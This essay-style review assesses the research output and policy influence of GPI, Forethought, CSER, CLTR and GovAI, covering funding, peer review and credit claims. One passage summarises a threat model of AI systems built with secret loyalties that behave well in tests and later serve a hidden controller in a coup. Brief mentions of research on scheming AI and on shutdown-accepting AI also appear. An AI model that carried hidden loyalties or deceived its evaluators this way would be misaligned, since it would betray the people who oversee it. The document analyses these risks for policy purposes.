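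Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit tests would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and each further measure has less danger left to remove. For example, if an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and then a 10% chance of ending civilisation, the overall risk is 1%. Halving the first chance removes 0.5 percentage points, but halving the second afterwards removes only 0.25. Their claim is plausible, but they support it with reasoning and a graph they say is not to scale. For shelters that would mainly help later generations, they would let governments spend whatever citizens are willing to give, which at $5 per person would be $1.65 billion a year.

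The paper came out in 2024 in GPI's own working paper series and then in *Essays on Longtermism*, a book that three GPI researchers edited. It is among GPI's most useful papers for a treasury, and its usefulness did not depend on publication in a leading journal.

### A critic on the staff

Many longtermists believe that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, because the future could hold so many people that even a tiny reduction would outweigh almost anything else. David Thorstad, while a philosopher at GPI, argued against this belief in two papers published in leading journals, *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) and *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024).

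In the simplest version of the first argument, every century that humanity survives has the same value, and the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. The expected number of centuries to come is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which adds up to 4. If someone removed this century's risk completely but later centuries stayed as dangerous as before, the sum would be 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² and so on, or 5, a gain of one century. If the risk is 1% per century, the total goes from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one. So a higher risk per century does not make it more valuable to remove this century's risk, because it also shortens the future that we would be saving.

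Longtermists can avoid this result if the risk is high now but will soon become very low. If it falls to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving the present century is worth 10,000 centuries, and each percentage point of risk removed is worth 100 centuries. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good enough reason to expect such a fall. The second paper examines mistakes in longtermists' calculations, such as treating a reduction in this century's risk as a reduction in the risk for all time.

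Thorstad's objection barely affects Shulman and Thornley's argument, which counts ordinary lives saved within a decade. It is a serious problem for donors who fund this field because of the size of the future, and GPI was funded largely by such donors when Thorstad raised it. Thorstad also co-edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Hilary Greaves, GPI's founding director and a leading defender of the view. Academic incentives help explain why GPI employed a critic. Philosophers build their reputations by finding faults in well-known arguments, and editors do not mind if the fault embarrasses the author's employer. An institute that depends on a single message has much less reason to hire someone who might criticize it.

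### Theory without journals

MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded Forethought in mid-2024. They study how the world should manage the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. They planned to publish on their own site and as preprints, for "wonk-y folks" in think tanks, companies and government, and to leave most direct contact with policymakers to others. GPI had hoped to reach decision-makers less directly, through other academics.

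Forethought's *About us* page lists 14 staff, nine of them researchers. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for 16. Two wealthy donors funded its launch. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) recommend Forethought to donors they advise, but Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants, has not taken it on as a grantee. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, Forethought's director could not give the foundation's reasons, and called the organisation "a high variance bet" whose value is hard to estimate. Outside the university, Forethought is free of the faculty's hiring rules but still depends on a few rich people.

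It also made publishing much faster. Forethought put out more than 20 papers in its first year, and its *William MacAskill* page lists 14 pieces from January to June 2026, most of them co-written or part of a series. By contrast, Greaves and MacAskill's main defence of longtermism was circulating by 2021 but did not appear in a book until 2025. In November 2026 Forethought published an essay by James Tillman on AI models that keep improving when they use far more computing power on a problem than they ever did in training. Tillman thinks companies began to master this only within the previous year. A journal article on this would probably have come out too late to be much use.

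At Forethought, colleagues review research in place of journal referees. *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, by Lizka, a researcher there, and the replies from other staff describe weekly comments on drafts, seminars and long whiteboard sessions. Lizka values quick feedback from people who already know the background, but sharing so much background is also a drawback. A new research fellow worried about being in "a bit of an echo chamber", and another colleague wrote that the six researchers at the time had "fairly correlated views". Lizka thought they relied too heavily on a narrow group of writers on AI. Someone else agreed that their views were similar but thought most of the researchers had reached them independently.

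The staff also disagreed about whether to hire people who expect AI to be a normal technology. One thought it would be "frustrating and unproductive" to work with them every day, but that a week's visit might be great. Another thought such people could fit in if they were open to changing their minds.

Although its staff agree with one another, Forethought has criticised the field's older ideas. *Against Maxipok*, published in the organisation's newsletter in early 2026, challenges Bostrom's rule that altruists should above all maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome for humanity. Forethought's *Better Futures* series argues for aiming at an excellent future as well as at survival. But these criticisms give Forethought more to work on, whereas Thorstad's gave donors a reason to spend less on the whole subject.

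### Coups, character and the evidence of uptake

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Advanced AI could remove that check in three ways. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could build systems with secret loyalties, which behave well in tests but later serve whoever secretly controls them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a takeover.

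These dangers can reinforce one another. The head of an AI company might first replace the engineers with obedient systems, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would make its successors secretly loyal too, and eventually an army would buy them. Forethought recommends that companies forbid their models to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and share powerful systems with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to seize power. One objection is that a leader bent on taking power would remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes this risk, but replies that no one person can remove all the safeguards, and that they may stop the opportunity for a coup from arising.

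A year later, MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, examined how AI systems behave when they have some discretion. A forum version, *AI character is a big deal*, gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a satellite warning of American missiles in 1983. Protocol required him to report an attack, and a report would very likely have led to a nuclear reply, but he correctly judged that the warning was a false alarm. As AI systems come to advise leaders and run organisations, more decisions of this kind will depend on how companies have trained them. MacAskill and Davidson reply to their main critics, among other things, that some changes to an AI's character have large benefits and small drawbacks, and that early choices may be hard to reverse.

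Forethought claims several kinds of influence on its *Donate* page. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranked extreme concentration of power second on its list of problems, and told Forethought that Forethought's research was a main influence on the new ranking. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, founded a fund for AI safety companies, and Forethought attributes this to its research. Forethought's researchers contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a review of AI's abilities and risks backed by 33 countries and several international bodies. Forethought also advises staff at leading AI companies, and believes its work has influenced their plans.

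The change at 80,000 Hours is real but weak evidence, since MacAskill co-founded that organisation too. A new investment fund is better evidence, because Ralston had money and a reputation at stake. The claim about AI companies matters most and is the hardest to check, because Forethought doesn't name a company or a safeguard that changed. The order of events on AI character is also unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI had both written documents on how their models should behave before the 2026 paper came out, but Forethought had been advising companies on such documents in 2025. Forethought has not named any government that adopted one of its proposals. It has since hired Stefan Torges to turn research into action, which suggests that its founders no longer expect good ideas to spread on their own.

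### The argument over peer review

Much of the research on making AI safe now comes from companies and nonprofits, whose staff often publish it without waiting for peer review. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, describes what the field has gained and lost by publishing this way. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Reviewing is also hard and unpaid, and enough academics now use ChatGPT to do it for them that a major machine-learning conference has condemned the practice.

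But people who skip peer review can miss what outsiders already know. Language researchers complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep reinventing existing methods. Another group of researchers compares studies of "scheming" AI (systems that secretly pursue their own goals) to the ape-language research of the 1970s. They fear that a few close-knit authors will see what they expect to see, as the ape researchers did.

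An older dispute is about whether journals reward the wrong topics. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, called for more peer-reviewed papers. Critics replied that academics choose problems they can finish quickly with today's systems and neglect the hard ones. The post's author thought some of that would be healthy, since papers force people to state a definite problem and show progress on it. One critic also warned donors that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety may spend it on its professors' existing work under a new label, whereas a donor can judge a particular project on its merits.

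GPI's record weakens the complaint about delay, because its working papers were available years before publication. The complaint about topics is stronger, since GPI's list includes two papers on adding up value in a relativistic universe, while nearly all of its AI papers date from 2023 or later. But journals can publish practical work too. Thornley published a paper in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024 on designing AI systems that let people switch them off, and presented experiments on the idea at a technical conference the next year.

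Referees help most when an outsider can check each step, as with Thorstad's arithmetic. They could help less with the report on coups, because nobody has data on machine armies with secret loyalties. Lizka guesses that only about 50 people think seriously about the kind of question Forethought studies, so a journal would struggle to find reviewers who were both expert and independent. Scholars of military coups might be more useful, since they could check the history and politics even if they knew little about AI.

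How much credibility a journal adds depends on the audience. Engineers at AI companies read preprints and can judge the work themselves. A minister or a sceptical economist usually can't, and has more reason to care whether independent experts have approved a paper. Forethought could get some of the scrutiny that journals provide by paying hostile outsiders to review its main reports and publishing their comments, which would take weeks rather than years. These reviews would probably catch most of the errors that referees catch, but they would not have the authority of a leading journal.

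## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience: two ways into British government

CSER and CLTR both try to persuade British ministers and officials to prepare for catastrophes. CSER is a research centre at the University of Cambridge, and its staff came to policy from academia. CLTR is a think tank in Whitehall, London's government district, and its founders had worked in government. Both have made public claims about the policies they changed, and they have good reason to make those claims sound impressive.

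The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) set it up in 2012, hoping to turn "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" to keeping humanity alive. But CSER says its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015. It then grew to a full-time team of fourteen.

### What Cambridge told the assessors

Every few years British funding bodies grade the research of university departments in an exercise called the Research Excellence Framework, and universities with better grades get more public money. Since 2014 the assessors have also graded "impact", meaning any effect or benefit outside academia. In 2021 impact made up a quarter of the overall result. Departments demonstrate impact with short case studies, and Cambridge's philosophers submitted one about CSER.

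The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* credited CSER's "research and lobbying activity" with getting governments and AI companies around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and take measures against it. The official form allowed about 750 words for this and about ten items of evidence. It had no section on what would have happened without the research.

CSER supplied twelve items of evidence. Six are testimonials, and several of the others prove only that CSER did some work.

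| Claim | Evidence submitted | What the evidence can establish |
|---|---|---|
| CSER influenced the Future of Life Institute | Testimonial from that institute's president | The president valued CSER's help |
| CSER worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, to the benefit of both | Testimonial from its vice-chair | The vice-chair thought both gained influence |
| CSER had a significant influence on the European Commission's white paper on AI | A copy of CSER's own advice | CSER sent advice |
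| CSER raised existential risk at high-level meetings | Web pages about two events | The events took place |
| CSER inspired the Finnish government to commission a report | Testimonial from a Finnish professor | An outsider believed it |
| CSER's chair contributed to the Pope's 2015 encyclical on climate change | The encyclical | The Pope wrote about the subject |
| Officials took notice of CSER's report on the misuse of AI | A footnote in a House of Lords report and one in an American report | Somebody preparing each report knew of it |

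A testimonial is good evidence when the writer made the decision in question and gains nothing from praising CSER. A letter from the Finnish foreign ministry would therefore have been worth more than one from a professor. Des Browne, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's vice-chair and a former British defence secretary, was also a visiting researcher at CSER by June 2021.

The Vatican claim is the most striking, and it is partly convincing. Partha Dasgupta, an economist who chaired CSER, helped organise a workshop there in May 2014 and afterwards urged the Pope in person to talk about climate change. The Vatican published a report from the workshop in April 2015, with Dasgupta as one of its four corresponding authors, and the encyclical followed a month later. But all of this happened before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started work, so it owes more to Dasgupta's standing than to CSER's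 research. The case study nevertheless attributes all the impact it describes to research by "CSER philosophers", presumably because it counted towards philosophy's grade.

None of this makes the case study dishonest, since a department that wrote "we probably made a small difference" would lose money to one that did not. CSER's researchers have been franker when writing for one another. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a 2021 guide by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes for CSER staff and similar institutes, warns that officials sometimes never use the advice they get, and that it can be hard to trace an effect or claim credit for it. Its checklist includes the question of what would have happened if the researchers had not got involved, which is missing from the government's form.

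The guide also notes that applications for academic jobs usually have no section for policy work. Such work can therefore earn money for a university while harming the researcher's career.

### From a journal paper to a draft law

CSER's best-documented success began with research students at Cambridge. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, 2024) reports that CSER advised the students, who were studying how political systems around the world represent people not yet born. In 2018 Natalie Jones, a doctoral student and CSER affiliate, published a paper with Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan recommending an all-party parliamentary group for future generations. The paper appeared in a special issue of *Futures* that CSER's Adrian Currie edited.

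Such groups are informal clubs of members of both Houses of Parliament. They have no power over policy, but they can hold meetings, publish reports and win a cause supporters in several parties. The students and CSER's researchers looked for members. The method in the 2021 guide, which is close to that of any lobbyist, is to keep a database of parliamentarians and their interests, adapt a standard letter to each one, send cold emails, and go to the surgeries where MPs meet constituents. Once the organisers had enough supporters from different parties, they filled in Parliament's standard form.

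CSER ran the group's secretariat for its first year. The group held five events in Parliament on managing the risks of technology. Four CSER researchers spoke at them, and one of the four also wrote the report on the series. In late 2019 the group opened an inquiry into long-term thinking in policymaking, and it also advised civil servants in the department then responsible for digital policy. The group's coordinator told the assessors that it "would not exist" without CSER's research. CSER's own people had set the group up, which makes this easy to believe and also means that much of the group's work was CSER's work done in the group's name.

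The bill came through John Bird, a member of the House of Lords and co-founder of *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell. He became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and visited CSER on 1 March to discuss a campaign and a bill on future generations. CSER researchers joined the drafting sessions, and the text included some of the *Futures* paper's recommendations. Bird confirmed to the assessors that the campaign would not have started, and the draft bill would not exist, without CSER.

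This is the best testimonial in the case study, because Bird made the decision to go ahead, but it may still overstate CSER's influence. Wales had passed a Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, three years before the paper came out, so a British peer could already have taken the idea from there. CSER more likely affected when Bird acted and what the bill contained.

The bill passed the Lords but ran out of time in the House of Commons, so it never became law. The 2021 guide describes it under the heading "Creating a UK Government Bill", but it was a private member's bill, introduced by Bird and not by the government. Private members' bills seldom get through the Commons unless ministers make time for them. The 2024 account credits the parliamentary group with the briefing paper that helped win support for the bill, but not with any change in law or policy. Rios Rojas and colleagues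 think the bill still "raised the issue of the long term in UK politics". It may have done so, but that did not oblige ministers to act.

For a funder, the episode is still fairly encouraging. A few students and researchers took an idea from a journal through one House of Parliament, probably at little cost, but they lacked the government's support.

### The Malicious Use report and OpenAI

In February 2018, 26 people from CSER, FHI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, about how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda. It came out of a workshop that CSER and FHI organised together. The report suggests that AI researchers take more care over what they publish, and in some cases assess the risks first.

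The University of Cambridge claimed that OpenAI then "started to implement this new norm", and that in early 2019 it delayed publishing some results "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". OpenAI did delay the full release of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It at first released only a smaller version, saying that people might use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, and released the full model in November 2019. The timing also fits the claim, since the recommendation came a year before OpenAI's decision.

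The evidence that one caused the other is a testimonial from a programme lead at Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and nonprofits. The coalition's staff were well placed to see the debate that OpenAI's decision set off among AI researchers, but they had not made the decision. CSER researchers later worked with the coalition on a more detailed report about publication norms.

A bigger problem with the claim is that OpenAI's own staff helped write the report. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei were both at OpenAI when they co-wrote it, and the lead author, Miles Brundage, moved there from FHI later in 2018. This makes it more likely that the report's thinking lay behind the decision on GPT-2, but much less likely that CSER persuaded OpenAI. A small circle of people in Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco seem to have worked out the idea together, and some of them then had the chance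 to try it. CSER deserves a share of the credit for bringing them together, but calling the result "the CSER recommendation" is unfair to FHI and everyone else who wrote the report.

The case study also lists the report among six outputs that had "all been peer reviewed", but cites it only as a preprint. If the report had influence, this was probably due more to its authors' positions than to peer review.

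The report led to a series of workshops, which are firmer evidence that British officials took an interest. They covered "epistemic security", or how a society can protect its ability to tell what is true when propaganda gets cheaper to produce. CSER ran them with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, and with the defence ministry's own science laboratory. The laboratory gave its own staff's time to the workshops, which shows more interest than praise for the report would.

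### CSER since the assessment

CSER joined two other Cambridge centres in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023. By June 2026, its director was S. M. Amadae, its first master's students were about to graduate, and it planned to admit its first doctoral students in autumn 2027. Teaching may now be CSER's most distinctive activity, since a think tank cannot award degrees, but it will take years to learn whether its graduates run their departments differently.

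CSER's practical work has spread beyond Parliament. Physics Today describes a researcher's project on a bond index that would help large investors see what their money pays for and, if they wish, avoid fossil fuels or AI. CSER also places people inside government agencies, which is closer to the work of a think tank. Someone working in an agency can find out what officials are about to decide, which an academic in Cambridge usually learns too late. The article does not name the agencies or any decision that the placements changed.

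CSER has also helped the World Health Organization set up a way of spotting new technologies that could affect public health. Its researchers reviewed the available methods, interviewed WHO staff, designed a system with them and coached them through its first use. Researchers and officials co-wrote two publications, which gave the officials a stake in the result and added to the researchers' CVs. Co-authorship seems a sensible way round the career problem, though it works only where officials are free to publish.

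### A think tank run by former officials

CLTR began under the name Alpenglow. According to the *Angus Mercer* and *Sophie Dannreuther* pages of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), its founders had both worked at the Department for International Development. Mercer, a lawyer, had been the department's head of external affairs and had written speeches for the minister in charge. Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government. Both became research affiliates of CSER.

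The founders set up the Centre for Long-Term Resilience because officials spend so much time on immediate political problems that they neglect slower, larger ones. It says it gives the government "extra hands". It lists effective altruism, academic work on existential risk, private-sector risk management and civil service reform among its inspirations. It now concentrates on AI and biological threats, and leaves nuclear weapons and climate change to others.

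In its early days CLTR was mainly a broker between academics and officials. CSER's 2021 guide recommends it, by its old name, to researchers who want to advise the Cabinet Office, both for introductions and for training in how meetings with officials work. The guide advises academics to agree the agenda beforehand, bring substantial evidence and follow a script, and it firmly advises against improvising.

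CLTR later hired its own experts. In *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*, it announced that it had hired a doctor who had co-led FHI's biosecurity team. As an independent employer, CLTR did not need a philosophy faculty's approval to hire someone whose expertise Oxford had helped to develop.

CLTR's money comes largely from the same philanthropists who support the rest of the field. By June 2022 it had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum entry on CLTR. Jaan Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, provides most of the fund's money. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* announces a further £4 million over three years for general support, plus up to £3 million to match what CLTR raises elsewhere. If CLTR raised £3 million elsewhere, it would have £10 million in total, or about £3.3 million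 a year, roughly three times FHI's budget in 2017.

General support matters for this kind of work because nobody can predict which consultation or bill will come up next. Between March and May 2024, for example, CLTR says it wrote a brief for the science department on how the companies building the most advanced AI should manage risk, and sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks, meaning long-running problems rather than sudden emergencies. In the same three months it published papers on disinformation and on AI tools for biology, gave evidence to committees in both Houses, and took part in a round table with the science secretary, Michelle Donelan. It also briefed the Labour Party, which was then in opposition and won the general election that July, on how a government should organise its risk management.

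Few academics could keep this up and still publish. However, most of the list shows only that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was active, since an official can thank someone for a brief and then ignore it. The six commentaries are better evidence because they were on drafts, which civil servants usually show only to people whose opinions they want. This suggests that the Cabinet Office trusted CLTR, but it doesn't show that the assessments improved.

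### *Future Proof* and the policies that followed

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), CLTR's best-known publication, set out what the British government should do over the following twelve months about extreme risks. It combined CLTR's knowledge of government with the scholars' knowledge of the risks. Eight other people contributed, mostly from FHI and CSER.

The summary lists 19 recommendations and gives costs for ten of them, which total £53.4 million a year plus a one-off £3 million. Nearly two thirds of the annual cost is for computing power, which researchers in AI safety and other socially useful fields would get free. Most of the rest is cheap by government standards. The authors timed the report for a spending review, in which the Treasury settles departments' budgets, and compared their costs with the more than £300 billion Covid-19 had cost Britain in 2020.

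Five years later, we can check what happened to some of these ideas, with separate tests for adoption and influence. A government adopts a recommendation if it does roughly what the authors asked. The authors influenced the government only if it would otherwise have done something different, or done the same thing later.

**Risk management** was the subject of the most ambitious administrative proposal, which would cost £8.3 million a year. Ord and colleagues wanted a Chief Risk Officer and "three lines of defence", a system large companies use. In the usual version, the departments that face a risk are responsible for managing it, a central team sets standards and challenges them, and independent auditors check both. Ord also put the plan to a parliamentary inquiry, in *Three lines of defence*.

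The government gave the centre more responsibility for risk, as Ord and colleagues wanted, but through a directorate and a committee of ministers rather than a Chief Risk Officer. In the Resilience Framework of December 2022, which later became evidence in the public inquiry into Covid-19, the UK Government (2023) described a new Resilience Directorate that would work on preventing risks as well as dealing with their consequences. Ministers went further after the inquiry's first report. The UK Government's *Module 1 Implementation Update* describes renewed oversight of each catastrophic risk by the Cabinet Office and the responsible department, with a committee of ministers to settle the larger questions. CLTR was still urging Labour to adopt the three-line model in spring 2024, so the Conservatives had evidently not adopted it by then.

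It is hard to see much influence here. *Future Proof* acknowledges that the government had already promised a national resilience strategy in its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy. A public inquiry then followed into the Covid-19 pandemic, which had killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Given both, the government would have reorganised its emergency planning even without a think tank's recommendations.

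**Biosecurity** is a better case for the authors. They asked the government to make one body responsible for preparing for the full range of biological threats, at £1 million a year. They also wanted a £3 million prize for clinical metagenomics, which reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample so that doctors can find a germ they were not looking for. The Future of Humanity Institute called the proposed body a National Centre for Biosecurity in a summary of the report.

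The UK Government's 2023 *Biological Security Strategy* promised formal leadership and a dedicated coordination unit in the Cabinet Office. In the foreword to the *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2025), the minister Pat McFadden wrote that metagenomics could find an unexpected pathogen in the first few patients instead of months later. By the following summer, according to the 2026 implementation report, the government was trying out the method on patients and sewage. It had also pledged "significant investment" in a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. Ministers therefore adopted most of the proposals, but chose a coordination unit and several centres instead of a single body, and surveillance instead of a prize.

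Covid-19 explains why a government would want a biosecurity strategy, but not every detail of the strategy. *Future Proof* also asked for a Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring scientists and security officials together, and *IR Call for Evidence*, a submission to the Integrated Review, made the same request in the same words. The 2023 strategy announced a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council. The matching names make it likely that somebody in government had read the proposal, but an official could instead have copied the name from the leadership council Britain already had for synthetic biology.

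CLTR and its allies also had several chances to be heard. When the government asked for evidence to help revise an older strategy, a group that included CSER researchers submitted its views in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022). CLTR welcomed the new strategy in *Publication of the refreshed Biological Security Strategy* and praised its 15 goals for 2030. CLTR and the academics probably affected the contents of the strategy, though not the decision to have one.

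**AI expertise** in government has grown far beyond what the report proposed. Ord and colleagues suggested spending £1.5 million a year on a British version of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists in legislators' offices. In November 2023 the government instead founded what is now the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the science department that tests advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that it has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than companies do, and has found dozens of weaknesses in models before their release. It cannot compel companies to hand over their models, so it depends on their goodwill.

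The government thus met the report's aim in a different and much more expensive way. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, seventeen months after *Future Proof*, and made AI a subject that prime ministers wanted to talk about. CLTR itself links the government's progress on resilience to Covid-19 and to "extraordinary AI progress such as ChatGPT". But Jade Leung, one of the eleven contributors to *Future Proof*, later became the institute's chief technology officer. The field may have influenced the government more by supplying people to hire than by making recommendations, and comparing the report with later policy would not reveal that influence.

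### Why credit is so hard to assign

CLTR's skill at timing makes its influence hard to measure. When the report came out, Mercer pointed out that the government had already committed to an AI strategy, a resilience strategy and a biosecurity review. The authors wrote recommendations that would fit into all three. This is sensible, since officials can use a proposal that arrives while they are drafting, but it also means that the proposals most likely to succeed are often those the government was already inclined to accept.

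CSER's bill had the opposite problem. Almost nobody in government was planning a law on future generations, so CSER could have claimed much of the credit if the bill had passed, but that lack of interest was also much of the reason it failed. A funder who looks only at adopted policies will therefore tend to favour advisers who ask for what ministers already want and undervalue those who attempt something harder.

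The comparison is also weaker evidence about universities and think tanks than it first appears, because the two organisations so often acted together. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, which came after *Future Proof*, was a joint submission by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer from FHI, CSER and CLTR. Among other things, it proposed that Britain work with countries such as Australia and Japan towards an international treaty on extreme risks. CLTR knew which consultation was open and how to write for it, and the universities had people who had spent years on the subject. If the government had taken up the idea, all three organisations could have reported it to their funders as a success, and a donor who added up their claims would have counted it three times.

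Better evidence probably exists in government files. The 2021 guide advises CSER's researchers to ask their contacts for the "action notes" that officials write after a meeting, which list what the government has agreed to do. Drafts of a strategy from before and after CLTR commented on it would be even more useful, because they would show which sentences changed. Officials would rarely let an adviser publish such papers, but some might tell a funder in confidence what they had changed and why.

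## GovAI and METR: research for governments and AI companies

AI companies decide which models to build, how to test them and when to release them, so anyone who wants to reduce AI risks has reason to advise them as well as governments. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, advise both. Neither belongs to a university or takes money from AI companies. But they need the companies' cooperation, and METR can do much of its work only when a company gives it access.

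### Why GovAI left Oxford

GovAI studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. According to GovAI, the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it at Oxford in 2018, as the successor to a research group at Yale and a programme at FHI. In 2021 it left the university to become a nonprofit, and there are two accounts of why.

GovAI says that Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The university would not let Dafoe hold both posts, and GovAI could be an Oxford research centre only if its director had a post there. In the Future of Humanity Institute's own history, Sandberg writes instead that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the philosophy faculty had imposed.

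Both accounts can be true. When GovAI announced the change, it said it had already been considering a nonprofit, partly because it would involve much less administration and most of its members worked outside Oxford. Dafoe's new job probably explains the timing, and the faculty's rules explain why the team did not look harder for a way to stay. Each side also had a reason for its emphasis. In 2021 several FHI staff still needed the university's permission to help with the new organisation, so GovAI had to be polite, whereas Sandberg wrote after the faculty had closed FHI.

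Oxford may also have objected to the obvious conflict of interest in having an AI company's employee run a centre that studies how to regulate such companies. That would be a better reason than bureaucracy. GovAI's departure from the university removed Oxford's objection, but the conflict remained because Dafoe still co-led GovAI while working at DeepMind.

### A second host

When GovAI left Oxford in 2021, Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, became its fiscal sponsor. This meant that GovAI had no legal existence of its own and the charity's trustees had the final say over it. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) says that GovAI completed its separation on 15 November 2024, which is why GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its "first full year as an independent organization".

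Effective Ventures, the second host, also had problems. It lists a Charity Commission inquiry among its main risks, and it hired public relations advisers after the collapse of the FTX Foundation, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity. In November 2023 its trustees decided to turn all its projects into separate organisations, and Forethought left in February 2025.

Becoming independent of Effective Ventures added to GovAI's costs. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its operations team more than doubled in 2024, largely to take over work that Effective Ventures had done. GovAI also spent about $800,000, or 13% of its spending that year, on lawyers and other contractors. It now consists of an American charity and a British company that the charity controls.

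### How GovAI grew

GovAI had about ten people when it relaunched as a nonprofit in early 2022. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI at its largest, and its spending had nearly doubled in a year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $6.07m | $11.9m |
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | 30 | 40 |
| Three-month fellows | 36 | 81 (or 74) |
| Applications for fellowships | 9,700 | 18,000 |
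| Research scholars on one-year posts | 14 | 15 |

The 2025 report gives two figures for the number of fellows. The director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in an opening note that 74 people took part, while the main text gives 81 and calls this a 125% increase on the year before. The higher figure is probably right, because GovAI had 36 fellows in 2024, and increasing 36 by 125% gives 81. GovAI does not explain the 74, which may be an earlier count.

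Leaving Oxford explains only part of this growth. GovAI went from 11 researchers to 17 in 2025, which a group that belonged to the philosophy faculty could hardly have done. But interest in AI policy also grew rapidly over the same period. Applications for GovAI's fellowships rose 27-fold in two years, from 670 in 2023. Donors and applicants would probably have come to GovAI wherever it was, and leaving Oxford allowed it to make use of them.

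GovAI stayed in the city of Oxford until April 2025, and for some years shared a building there with FHI and the Global Priorities Institute. It then moved to King's Cross in central London to be nearer to officials, other nonprofits and a larger pool of recruits. That November its new office hosted talks by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, and Jade Leung, who was at the launch of FHI's AI governance programme in 2017 and now advises the prime minister on AI. GovAI also ran its first Washington fellowship in 2025 and planned to open an office there the following year.

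### Fellows, secondments and the European code

Most of GovAI's fellows are new to the field. They spend three months on a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet potential employers. The 2025 fellows went on to the AI Security Institute in London, to think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation, and to Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Research scholars, who stay for a year, left for the AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. About 60% of past fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing.

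GovAI surveyed past fellows in 2024, and on average they thought the fellowship had brought their careers forward by a year and increased their impact by half. They are poor judges of this, because they cannot know what they would have done otherwise and have good reason to be grateful. GovAI now gets more than 200 applications for each place, so the people it picks would often have found good jobs without it. It could find out how much difference the fellowship makes by following up the applicants who only just missed a place. If 50% of them were working in AI governance a year later, compared with 60% of fellows, the fellowship would be responsible for about ten percentage points. GovAI has recently built a database of its past fellows' careers, so it would only need to collect the data on these applicants.

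GovAI also lends its staff to public bodies. In 2024 some worked in Britain's science department and at the AI Security Institute. In both 2024 and 2025 two people worked in the foresight unit of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy. Like CSER's placements in government agencies, these secondments let researchers learn early what officials are planning. But secondees work for their hosts, so GovAI can claim little credit for what they do there.

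The clearest case of GovAI staff shaping official rules is in the European Union. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and a code of practice sets out how they can meet those duties. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code. This is stronger evidence of influence than a testimonial or a footnote, because a vice-chair helps decide what goes into the text. But the EU would have produced a code without him, and GovAI does not identify any passage that would have been different.

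### Research for people with decisions to make

GovAI's research is mostly much more practical than FHI's was. A good example is Luca Righetti's December 2025 report on bioterrorism. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score does not show how much danger the public is in. Righetti built a simple risk model that estimates that danger from test scores, using historical cases, expert opinion and data on how often comparable events happen.

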